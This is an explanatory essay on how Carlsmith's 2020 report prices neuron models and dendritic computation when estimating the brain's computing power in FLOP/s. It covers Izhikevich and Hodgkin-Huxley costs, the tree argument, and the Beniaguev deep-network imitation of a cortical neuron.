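# Neuron models and dendritic computation in Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

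## How Carlsmith's estimate prices a neuron

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons, and since the 1950s researchers have tried to work out how powerful a computer would have to be to do what those cells do. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concludes that 1e13 to 1e17 floating point operations per second (FLOP/s) is probably enough. A floating point operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation, and 1e13 means a 1 followed by 13 zeros. The V100, a chip that sold for about $10,000 in 2020, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s.

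Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and put the chance that they require more than 1e21 at under 10%. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the work, wanted the estimate to help forecast when AI systems might match human abilities. Carlsmith trained in philosophy and drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, who disagreed about a good deal. Much of the disagreement concerns how much arithmetic is needed to model one neuron.

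### The neuron and the question

A typical neuron has a cell body (the soma), branching extensions that receive signals (the dendrites) and one long extension that carries signals away (the axon). Pumps in the cell's membrane keep ion concentrations inside and outside the cell unequal, so the inside sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. If inputs raise this voltage to a threshold near −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps, producing a spike, or action potential. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions between the axon's endings and other cells, usually on their dendrites. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that open channels in the receiving neuron and slightly raise or lower its voltage. Modellers often summarise the size of this change in one number, the synaptic weight. An average neuron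 has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has 1e14 to 1e15.

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would let a computer perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Simulating the brain's biology is a different task and could take almost any amount of computing power. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 1e43 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording made the same distinction in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording September 11 2019*, saying that reproducing the inputs and outputs of a task may be substantially easier than reproducing what goes on inside a particular brain as it performs the task.

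The estimate is also an amount of computing power that would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in the only bridge you know of. That many bricks will make a bridge, but a better engineer might need many fewer. So a computationally demanding neuron model raises the estimate only if there is some reason to think that a less demanding one would fail at the brain's tasks.

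### Charging by the spike and by the time-step

Of the four methods in the report, Carlsmith relies most on the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals it sends to other cells, so a model that reproduced every cell's signalling would reproduce the performance, whatever else it left out. The method counts computation separately for synaptic transmission, firing decisions (the mapping from a neuron's synaptic inputs to the spikes it sends out), learning and other kinds of signal. Carlsmith guesses that learning takes no more computation than synaptic transmission and that the other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemical messengers, add little.

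For synapses, Carlsmith counts each arrival of a spike at a synapse. Firing uses a lot of energy, so Peter Lennie was able to estimate in 2003, from the brain's energy supply, that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1. Multiplied by 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that gives 1e13 to 1e15 arrivals a second. The simplest way to model an arrival is one addition, in which the computer adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per arrival, which leaves room to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. Modeling the synapses therefore takes between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

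Simulating a neuron's firing decisions can take more compute than simulating its synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons a thousandfold or more. A standard simulation updates each neuron's voltage at every time-step, 1,000 times a second or more, but a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second, the synapses take 1,000 FLOP/s at one FLOP per spike. Updating the cell every millisecond with a popular simple model, which uses 13 FLOPs per update, takes 13,000 FLOP/s. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter considered the neurons' share negligible; in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, he described the compute for firing decisions as "in the noise".

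The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often neurons and synapses are updated. If synapses also needed an update every millisecond, they alone would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, and Carlsmith lists this among the ways the range could be too low. Neurons, on the other hand, might need updating less often than the estimate assumes. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a computer could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all its spike times for that period at once. In a network without loops, the period could be any length. The brain has many loops, so a neuron's spikes can affect its own later inputs, but they take time to travel back, and the period can safely be at least that long.

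How much computation this would save depends on the neuron model. The simplest models have a formula for the voltage between inputs, so the computer can skip to the next event. More realistic models have no such formula and would need some other shortcut. Rahul Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 book that Carlsmith cites, appears to assume a large saving, since he counts the 1,200 FLOPs needed to run a realistic neuron model for one millisecond only when the neuron spikes. At one spike a second, that comes to about 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, roughly a thousandth of what running the same model continuously would require.

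### The ladder of neuron models

The cheapest entry in Carlsmith's price list is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function that many artificial neural networks apply to the sum of a unit's inputs:

$$y = \max(0, x)$$

A ReLU has no voltage, memory or spikes, and its output resembles a firing rate. Carlsmith assigns it one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, or 100 FLOP/s per neuron. This is a high estimate, because Christiano told Open Philanthropy that a ReLU takes less circuitry than a single multiplication.

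An integrate-and-fire neuron does have a voltage, $V$, which leaks back towards its resting value while the input current $I$ pushes it around:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + RI$$

Here $\tau$ sets the speed of the leak and $R$ is the membrane's resistance. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets the voltage. For most of these compute estimates, Carlsmith relies on a 2004 comparison of neuron models by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who put models of this family at 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond. The simplest of them cannot reproduce some common behaviours of real neurons, such as firing more and more slowly under a steady input.

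Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable, $u$, which stands for the processes that pull the voltage back down after a spike:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.04v^2 + 5v + 140 - u + I, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = a(bv - u)$$

When $v$ reaches 30 millivolts, it drops to a value $c$ and $u$ rises by an amount $d$. Different settings of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ make the model imitate different types of neuron. Izhikevich's figure for the model is 13 FLOPs per millisecond, which breaks down roughly into seven operations for the first equation, three for the second, two to add the changes to the old values and one to check for a spike.

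The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which dates from 1952, describes the ion currents that produce the spike:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}m^3h(V - E_{Na}) - g_K n^4(V - E_K) - g_L(V - E_L)$$

The three terms after $I$ are the sodium current, the potassium current and a leak. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ describe how far the channels' gates stand open, and each follows an equation of its own,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x(V)(1 - x) - \beta_x(V)x$$

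in which the rates $\alpha_x$ and $\beta_x$ depend on the voltage through exponentials. Izhikevich counted 120 FLOPs for each step of 0.1 milliseconds, allowing ten for each exponential. There are six exponentials, so they account for half the bill. The rest of the sum is short. At 10,000 steps a second, 120 FLOPs a step makes 1.2e6 FLOP/s per neuron, and 1e11 neurons bring the total to 1.2e17, which Carlsmith rounds to 1e17.

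All the models so far treat the neuron as a single point. A detailed compartmental model divides the cell into many pieces, each with its own voltage and channel equations, and current flows between neighbouring pieces. Carlsmith's example is Hay and colleagues' 2011 model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cerebral cortex with a long dendritic tree. A deep network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to imitate that kind of detailed model ranks just below it in the computing power required.

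| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Time-step | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Simplest integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 ms | 5e14 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1e17 |
| Beniaguev network | 1e7 | 1 ms | about 1e21 |
| Hay compartmental model | 1e10 per ms (a guess) | not given | 1e24 (a guess) |

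The last row deserves little weight, because nobody counted the operations in the Hay model. Carlsmith took the FLOPs estimate for the Beniaguev network and multiplied it by about 1,000, because an early version of that work reported that the network ran some 2,000 times faster than the compartmental model. But the ratio of running times can differ from the ratio of operations, since one program may use its hardware far better than another. As a rough check, one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment requires 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, so a cell of a thousand such compartments would require about 1.2e6 FLOPs per millisecond, nearly four orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's guess. Extra channel types, synapses and finer time-steps would close some of that gap, though probably not all of it. There are also more detailed models than Hay's. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De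 Schutter, September 17, 2019*, the computational neuroscientist described newer three-dimensional models that include chemical reactions and resolve details of about 100 nanometres.

The rows with lower FLOP estimates have problems too. Carlsmith did not verify Izhikevich's counts, and the actual number of FLOPs varies with the programming language and the method of solving the equations. The time-step matters even more. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that, with some standard methods, large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only at very small steps, which Carlsmith puts at around 0.001 milliseconds. At 5 FLOPs a step, the whole brain would need 5e17 FLOP/s, more than in the Hodgkin-Huxley row. But Chris Eliasmith's simulated networks recognise handwritten numbers with similar neurons and steps of 1 millisecond.

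### Why the budget stops at Hodgkin-Huxley

Carlsmith's low estimate for firing decisions is 1e13 FLOP/s, based on the ReLU. He considers the Izhikevich model's 1e15 a decent default, and he caps the range at 1e17 because he believes a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be overkill. Several arguments support the cap, though none is very strong on its own.

Simpler models already predict real spikes fairly well. In a 2012 review, Naud and Gerstner reported that the better ones predict 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, and 60 to 100% for a class of fast-spiking cells. (Not all spikes are predictable, because a neuron does not respond identically when an experimenter repeats the same input.) In these tests, however, the experimenter injects a fluctuating current straight into the soma of a neuron in a dish. De Schutter agreed that the fits are very accurate, better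 than those of current biophysical models, but told Open Philanthropy that they provide no information about what happens to synaptic input in the dendrites. A 2014 experiment by Naud and colleagues partly addressed this objection by injecting current into the main dendrite as well as the soma, though two injection sites are far fewer than a neuron's thousands of synapses. A model with two compartments predicted 72% of the predictable spikes in that experiment.

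Results from working circuits avoid the problem of artificial inputs but have other problems. Models of the retina do well on natural images, and researchers know both the retina's task and its inputs, but the retina may be a poor guide to the cortex. In 2007, Song and colleagues predicted spikes in one region of the hippocampus from spikes in another, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95% accuracy, in rats performing a memory task. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the measure treats milliseconds without spikes, since a model that never predicted a spike would be right in most milliseconds. There is also no agreed standard for how good a prediction has to be. Carlsmith draws an analogy to a program that predicts the volume and turn-taking of a conversation but can't produce one meaningful sentence.

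In the stomach of crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons generate the rhythms that drive the muscles, and single-compartment models reproduce those rhythms. Very different settings of the cells and synapses produce nearly the same rhythm, which suggests that models can leave out much of the biological detail. But these models are of the Hodgkin-Huxley type, so their success is evidence that 1e17 is enough and little evidence about whether less would do. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, also pointed out to Carlsmith that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions between modes of operation. There may also be a selection effect, with simple models succeeding only in the circuits that happen to suit them.

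Izhikevich wrote in 2003 that his two equations differ from a whole class of Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. If so, the extra computation between 1e15 and 1e17 adds very little. Dong Song, who models the hippocampus, agreed that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations contain a lot of redundancy. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Dong Song September 19 2019* he also judged that the Izhikevich model is probably not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and neither are linear integrate-and-fire neurons. He wanted a spiking model with a richer range of behaviour. His view counts against the 1e15 default but not against the cap of 1e17.

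Christiano told Open Philanthropy that it is hard to describe any function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley model is a good building block because of some feature that simpler ones lack. This carries some weight as a computer scientist's judgement, but people who favour high estimates can accept it, because they need only hold that a neuron's overall input-output mapping is complicated. Other experts argued that a neuron receives and sends too few bits for this mapping to be very complex. Carlsmith liked the argument but could not make it work in general, because short inputs can pose very hard problems. The number RSA-240 is only about 800 bits long, yet factoring it took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons presumably do not factor large numbers, but a limit on bits alone does not show that what they do takes little computation. Carlsmith also gives some weight to the success of artificial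 networks built from very simple units.

### What the experts think

Carlsmith's impression was that a substantial fraction of the computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter, maybe a majority, would call Hodgkin-Huxley overkill. Anthony Zador, for example, held in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* that integrate-and-fire neurons or something like them are adequate, and that the timing of spikes matters but the details of how the cell generates them matter little. He acknowledged that his views come mainly from "gut feeling and scientific aesthetic".

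De Schutter held nearly the opposite view. He told Open Philanthropy that no one can yet put a limit on the biological detail that might be relevant, and he thought many common simplifications were just convention in the field. Stephen Larson works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons. The simulation still does not behave like the real animal across a wide range of conditions, and in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson 2019 2020*, he cited that experience as a reason to doubt very simplified neuron models. It is unclear how far the worm supports him, since a shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to be holding the project back. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants favoured a level of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated would require between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s, though attendees of such workshops are not a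 random sample.

These disagreements seem to come more from different starting points than from different evidence. Zador starts with a simple model that works and wants a reason to complicate it, whereas De Schutter starts with the biology and thinks any omission needs to be justified. There is so little data on what neurons do in a living brain that neither is likely to meet the other's standard of proof.

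Five years later, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still regarded the question of which details are necessary as unresolved and strictly empirical. They proposed to study it in worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies by collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual animals. Their goal is stricter than Carlsmith's, because they define an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A detail that turns out to be essential for emulation might therefore still be dispensable for performing tasks. They also reported that simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain are now limited more by memory and the links between processors, both of which Carlsmith's figures assume are adequate, than by raw processing power.

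The remaining argument for the cap concerns dendrites. Every model up to the single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model puts all of a neuron's inputs in one place, so 1e17 FLOP/s is enough to cover dendrites only if an addition that takes fairly little compute can represent them. Apart from the Beniaguev network, Carlsmith saw little positive evidence that dendrites change the estimate dramatically, but still named them as probably the largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed for firing decisions. That lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because experimenters cannot record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. For a brain model with one unit per neuron and one connection per synapse, Carlsmith gives about a 20% chance that the minimum compute needed is between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP/s, and about a 5% chance that it is higher.

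## Theoretical arguments about the cost of dendrites

### What happens in the branches

A point neuron adds up all its inputs, and its synapses differ only in weight. In a real neuron, the synapses are spread along dendrites that can be hundreds of micrometres long, and the effect of an input depends on its location and the activity of nearby synapses.

Some of this would happen even if a dendrite were just a leaky cable. An excitatory synapse pushes the local voltage towards a fixed level. If one input has already brought the voltage closer to that level, a second input next to it adds less than it would alone. Inputs on separate branches interfere with each other much less. An inhibitory synapse can also act as a leak that drains signals from further out on its own branch while barely affecting signals on other branches.

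Most dendrites are also active, meaning that they contain voltage-dependent channels, and enough input in one place can trigger a spike inside the dendrite. Sodium channels produce spikes of about a millisecond, and calcium channels produce slower ones. NMDA receptors can produce a similar effect. Magnesium ions block their channels at rest, and the block lifts only when the local voltage rises. Neighbouring inputs can therefore unblock one another's receptors and start a strong response that lasts tens of milliseconds. The same inputs would not produce this response if they were scattered. Spikes from the soma can also travel back into the dendrites, and Carlsmith notes that the cell may fire a burst if one arrives there together with the right input.

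For a small example of how this breaks the point-neuron picture, take the imaginary cell described by Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*. It has two branches with three inputs each. Every input $x_i$ is either on (1) or off (0), and the probability that the cell fires is

$$P = 0.06 + 0.40\,(x_1x_2x_3 + x_4x_5x_6)$$

Three active inputs raise the probability from 6% to 46% if they are on the same branch, but leave it at 6% if they are divided between the branches.

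No point neuron with six weights and a threshold can make this distinction. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 would have to reach the threshold together, and so would 4, 5 and 6, which means the six weights would have to total at least twice the threshold. But 1, 2 and 4 would have to fall short, and so would 3, 5 and 6, which means the same six weights would have to total less than twice the threshold. The branches therefore let the neuron compute something a point neuron can't, but they add little arithmetic, since the whole formula takes seven additions and multiplications.

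### How little is enough?

Several groups have looked for the smallest addition to a point neuron that reproduces the behavior of a cell with dendrites. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues ran a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, activated its synapses in many spatial patterns, and used a two-layer network to predict its average firing rate. In the network, each of the cell's several dozen thin end branches summed its inputs and applied an S-shaped function, and the soma summed the results and applied a final function. This network explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a single-layer network, so adding the branches accounted for two thirds of the variance that the simpler network missed. The timing of individual spikes could be harder to predict than the average rate.

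Ujfalussy and colleagues found in 2018 that an even simpler model may be enough. They took a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 2/3 of the cortex, validated against recordings from living animals, and gave it input patterns like those in a living brain. Their simplified model could have many layers of subunits, but a version that added up all the inputs and applied one nonlinear function to the total predicted the voltage at the soma with over 90% accuracy. This is impressive, but a neuron's voltage is below threshold most of the time, so a model could predict voltage well and still miss some of the moments that decide whether the cell fires.

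Li and colleagues (2019) kept the point neuron and added one current, which represents the interactions between inputs on the dendrites. They tested this model against experiments and against simulations of cells with realistic branches. Each pair of inputs needs its own coefficient, and 1,000 synapses form about 500,000 pairs, but only inputs that are active at the same time interact. If each synapse receives one spike a second and the effect lasts 20 milliseconds, about 20 inputs are active at any moment, and they form 190 pairs. At a few operations per pair every millisecond, simulating the whole brain would take several times 1e16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

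Some dendrites may make a neuron simpler to model. Their active channels can boost distant inputs that would otherwise fade on the way, so the total at the cell body is closer to a plain sum. In a neuron that helps locusts jump away from approaching objects, researchers think the biophysics of the dendrites and cell body carries out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a computer could perform directly.

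Experts who favour small corrections have roughly estimated their size. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that he recalled Bartlett Mel estimating that around five subunits per neuron would be enough. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), Eliasmith suggested treating the neuron as a two-layer network and guessed that this might double the computation.

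The main weakness of this evidence is that most of it compares models with other models. The computational neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann doubted that even the detailed models are obviously adequate. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann* (2019), he also pointed out that many dendritic effects are stronger when inputs arrive close together in space and time, and that there is evidence of such clustering in living animals. Random inputs would then make a neuron look more linear than it is, and easier to imitate. Ujfalussy and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using more realistic inputs, but with so little data from living brains, they partly had to guess what realistic inputs look like. Clustering may also matter less than Druckmann's point suggests. In a 2020 review that Carlsmith cites, Poirazi and Papoutsi wrote that clustering does not necessarily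 make dendritic spikes easier to trigger, although researchers had assumed that it does.

### The tree argument

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, suggested a more general reason to expect that modeling dendrites takes little extra compute. As Carlsmith presents it, the argument assumes that dendritic computation mostly consists of adding up some of the neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum.

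The next premise is that dendrites form a tree. Branches merge on the way to the soma, so each input enters at one place and each branch passes its result to one place. The number of nonlinear functions therefore can't exceed the number of inputs. Carlsmith leaves out the proof because it is long, but the basic idea is that every junction turns two or more signals into one, so 1,000 inputs can pass through at most 999 junctions before only one signal remains. Several functions in a row between two junctions add nothing, because one function could replace them all.

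The last premise is that each function takes little computation. Carlsmith allows 10 FLOPs, which is generous for something like a ReLU. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs then needs 1,000 additions and one function, or 1,010 FLOPs. Now divide the inputs among ten subunits. Each subunit needs 100 additions and a function, and the soma needs ten additions and a function of its own:

$$10 \times (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1{,}120$$

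That is only 11% more. In the most extreme tree, where each of 999 junctions performs one addition and applies one function, the total is 10,989 FLOPs, about 11 times the point neuron's total. The tree shape keeps these totals low. If every subunit could receive every input, as in many artificial networks, 1,000 subunits would need a million additions.

The premises are simplifications. A dendritic spike outlasts the input that caused it, so each subunit needs a few more operations to keep track of its recent past. Spikes that travel back from the soma don't fit a simple tree, in which signals flow only towards the soma, though the branches still have only limited ways to affect one another. The estimate of 10 FLOPs per subunit is the most doubtful premise. If each subunit needed its own set of Hodgkin-Huxley equations, it would take 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond instead, and 100 such subunits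 per neuron would bring the brain to about 1e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports that various experts were sympathetic to the argument and that Druckmann was sceptical.

### What the tree leaves out

Even if all the premises hold, the argument limits the wrong quantity, as Carlsmith concedes. It compares the dendritic functions with a model that performs 1,000 additions in every time-step. But the synaptic budget is based on spikes, and 1,000 synapses at one spike a second need only one addition per millisecond. If the neuron also has 100 subunits that must update every millisecond, they need another 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond.

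Carlsmith warns that this could raise the budget by a factor of 100 or 1,000 but does not give a total for the brain. With the same 10 FLOPs per function, the sum is

$$100 \text{ subunits} \times 10 \text{ FLOPs} \times 1{,}000 \text{ steps/s} \times 10^{11} \text{ neurons} = 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Five subunits per neuron would need 5e15 FLOP/s. A hundred would need 1e17, which is the top of the range, and 1,000 would need ten times that. Eliasmith's guess of a factor of two doesn't resolve this, because he was thinking of a case in which spikes through synapses already dominate the computation.

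Several changes would lower the total. Replacing the 10-FLOP function with a ReLU would divide it by at least ten, and so would updating every 10 milliseconds. The total also includes 100 subunits for every neuron, which can't be right. In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers counts 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons as granule cells of the cerebellum, which are tiny and have about four dendrites and 15 inputs each.

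A program could also skip inactive subunits. With about 20 active inputs at any moment, as in the example above, at most 20 subunits need updating, whether the neuron has 100 or 1,000. The estimate for the brain would then be about 2e16 FLOP/s, or 2e17 if neurons have 10,000 synapses each. The reduction would be smaller if dendritic spikes kept subunits active long after their inputs stopped.

### The higher estimates

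Others allow for a larger correction. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist who has also worked in neuroscience, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas* (2019) that active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more computation than a simple linear sum. If the linear sum takes 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s, the top of his range is 1e18 to 1e20 FLOP/s. He was describing what is conceivable, not giving a best guess. For a high-end estimate, Kording suggested to Open Philanthropy that a neuron might be equivalent to a three-layer network. Such a network would need little computation if its layers formed a tree, but possibly much more if they were fully connected.

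Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, had already included dendrites in a 2005 estimate. He assumed 1e14 connections that could each reset in five milliseconds, which gave about 1e16 synaptic events per second, and allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover the nonlinear interactions in dendrites. He offered the result, 1e19 calculations per second, as an upper bound for simulating a person's brain closely enough to preserve their personality. Much of that total comes from the assumed firing rate. At one spike per second per synapse, 1,000 calculations per event would give 1e17 calculations per second, which equals Carlsmith's cap.

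Dettmers arrived at a much higher figure, 1.075e21 FLOP/s, and called it a lower bound because it leaves out processes such as gene regulation and protein signalling. The calculation treats a neuron as a small convolutional network, an artificial network that slides a grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. For a Purkinje cell, a large neuron of the cerebellum, the filter has 10 × 1,000 × 5 entries, which stand for branches, dendrites and time-steps. Dettmers got the five time-steps by dividing the 80 to 200 milliseconds that people need to recognise an object into video frames.

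Dettmers's estimate is weak evidence that dendrites take a lot of compute to model. It comes to about 1e8 FLOP/s for each of the 10 trillion synapses that Dettmers assumes for the brain, and most of that seems to come from the analogy with convolution. A convolution reuses each input as the filter slides past, whereas a synapse stays in one place on one branch. The cerebellum also accounts for almost all of the total, although Dettmers writes that the cerebrum carries out almost all the important functions. The post describes Purkinje cells as summing their inputs linearly, so their share of the estimate can't come from complicated dendritic functions.

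### Complexity and resolution

People may also disagree about how complex a neuron is because they look at it on different scales. A recent analysis of recordings found that direct dependencies on relatively few other neurons explain more than 90% of the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of neurons' output in mice, and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*. This does not necessarily mean that these neurons are simple inside.

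Dehghani uses the six-input cell to show why that doesn't follow. An observer who sees all six inputs and fits an additive model captures 55.0% of the available information about whether the cell will fire. The share rises to 81.3% when the same cell is described with one variable for each branch, and to 98.9% with a single variable for the soma. The coarser descriptions also contain less information in total, so part of the apparent simplicity comes from discarding the complicated part.

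In this example, then, apparent complexity does depend on resolution. Dehghani proves this for constructed cases but does not measure how large the effect is in real neurons. The result is also limited evidence about FLOPs. A simulation that starts from spikes at synapses has to compute the soma's variable before it can use the simple relation at the soma, so success at the coarse scale does not show that the dendrites need few FLOPs. Since seven operations reproduce the cell exactly, the 45% that the additive model misses does not show that they need many.

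It is also possible that dendrites matter mainly for learning. von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, point out that if a neuron is equivalent to a deep network, this may suggest that dendrites are unnecessary, because artificial networks of point neurons can already do the same things. But those networks have an easy way to determine how each connection contributed to an error, which the brain seems to lack. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends that information back through the whole network, whereas a synapse has access only to nearby signals.

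A separate dendritic compartment could supply such a signal. In a 2014 model by Urbanczik and Senn that von Hünerbein and colleagues review, the dendrite's voltage predicts the soma's activity, and each synapse on the dendrite changes in proportion to the prediction error. The model needs only two compartments. A digital computer can send error signals anywhere, so even if the brain could not learn without dendrites, a computer might not need to simulate them to learn the same tasks.

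## Deep networks trained to imitate a neuron

The main evidence that dendrites take a lot of compute comes from an attempt to imitate one neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London simulated a neuron in detail and trained artificial networks to predict its output from its input. They suggested that, under certain assumptions, the size of the network can serve as an index of the neuron's computational power. Carlsmith's September 2020 report discussed a preprint dated March 2020, and the journal *Neuron* published the finished paper in September 2021.

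### The cell and its imitation

The neuron was Hay and colleagues' model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. Beniaguev and colleagues put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each of its 639 dendritic segments, for a total of 1,278 inputs, and drove them with random spikes. They varied the input rates over time so that the data would cover many situations. At the highest rates, the cell received as many spikes as it would from 8,000 excitatory synapses each delivering one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each delivering four. The cell fired about once a second.

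For every millisecond, the network had to predict the voltage at the soma and whether the cell would spike, using only the recent input spikes. The researchers first imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, for which a network with a single hidden unit was enough. The pyramidal cell was much harder to imitate. The researchers searched thoroughly among fully connected networks and found none that fitted it well, but a temporally convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units did. Each unit in such a network applies one set of weights to a sliding window of recent milliseconds, and each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before.

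The researchers measured spike prediction by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the network rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the cell fired than in one when it did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911, and it explained 94.6% of the variance in voltage.

Because spikes are rare, a network with a nearly perfect AUC can still raise more false alarms than there are real spikes. The cell is silent for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, and at the threshold the researchers chose, the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the silent ones. That is about two false alarms a second, compared with one real spike. Some are probably near misses, since a prediction one millisecond early counts as wrong. Even so, the network's spikes do not match the cell's one for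 one, and a stricter standard might require a larger network.

The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors, whose slow, voltage-dependent currents let neighbouring inputs interact, and raised the input rates to keep the cell firing once a second. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units then did just as well, with an AUC of 0.9913. The cell still had its branches and all its dendritic ion channels, so most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. But four hidden units were enough to imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses in a model of a different pyramidal cell.

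### From seven layers to 2e21 FLOP/s

In the first layer, each of the 128 units multiplies 35 milliseconds of all 1,278 inputs by its own weights. In each of the six later layers, every unit does the same with 128 inputs. The number of multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition, is

$$1{,}278 \times 35 \times 128 + 6 \times 128 \times 35 \times 128 \approx 9.2 \text{ million}$$

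At two FLOPs per multiply-add and 1,000 steps a second, imitating one neuron takes about 2e10 FLOP/s, and imitating 1e11 neurons takes about 2e21. Carlsmith made this calculation, and Beniaguev told him the per-cell figure looked about right. (The 1e21 in the earlier table of neuron models amounts to counting each multiply-add as one operation.) The total is 20,000 times the 1e17 cap. It is also twice 1e21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought had less than a 10% chance of being too little.

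Carlsmith found the result suggestive but did not treat it as strong evidence on its own. It was a single unpublished study, and he knew of no others like it. A better search might find a smaller network, and the brain's tasks may not require predicting voltage and individual spikes as precisely as this network did. He also noted that needing a large network to predict a neuron does not mean the neuron can do whatever the network can. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, but the hurricane can't do the supercomputer's other jobs. On the other hand, the total could be too low if the tasks depend on details that the simulated cell leaves out.

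Publication addressed some of these reservations. The study passed peer review, and according to the abstract of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the network also generalised well to inputs far outside its training data, which makes it less likely that the good fit was special to one kind of random input. The paper gave the required depth as five to eight layers. However, it was one group's study of one simulated cell type, and it did not lower the estimate. A forum comment, *Cortical neurons are well approximated by a deep neural network*, gives the width of the best-performing network as 256 units. Doubling the width of the seven-layer network would raise the total for the brain to about 5e21.

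Depth has little effect on the amount of arithmetic. The first layer does more than 60% of the multiplications, so using five layers instead of eight would save less than a fifth. Each unit in the first layer has 44,730 weights, because it has a separate weight for every input at each of 35 milliseconds. The popular summary of the result, that one neuron is equivalent to several hundred artificial ones, is therefore misleading about compute. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre where Beniaguev worked, puts the number at around 600 to 900 artificial point neurons.

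### Why 2e21 is probably too high

The least controversial correction concerns the number of neurons. Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain in 2009, of which only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Most of the rest are the cerebellum's granule cells, which have only a few inputs each and can't need a network built for 1,278. Counting only the cortex gives

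$$1.6 \times 10^{10} \text{ neurons} \times 1.8 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP/s} \approx 3 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

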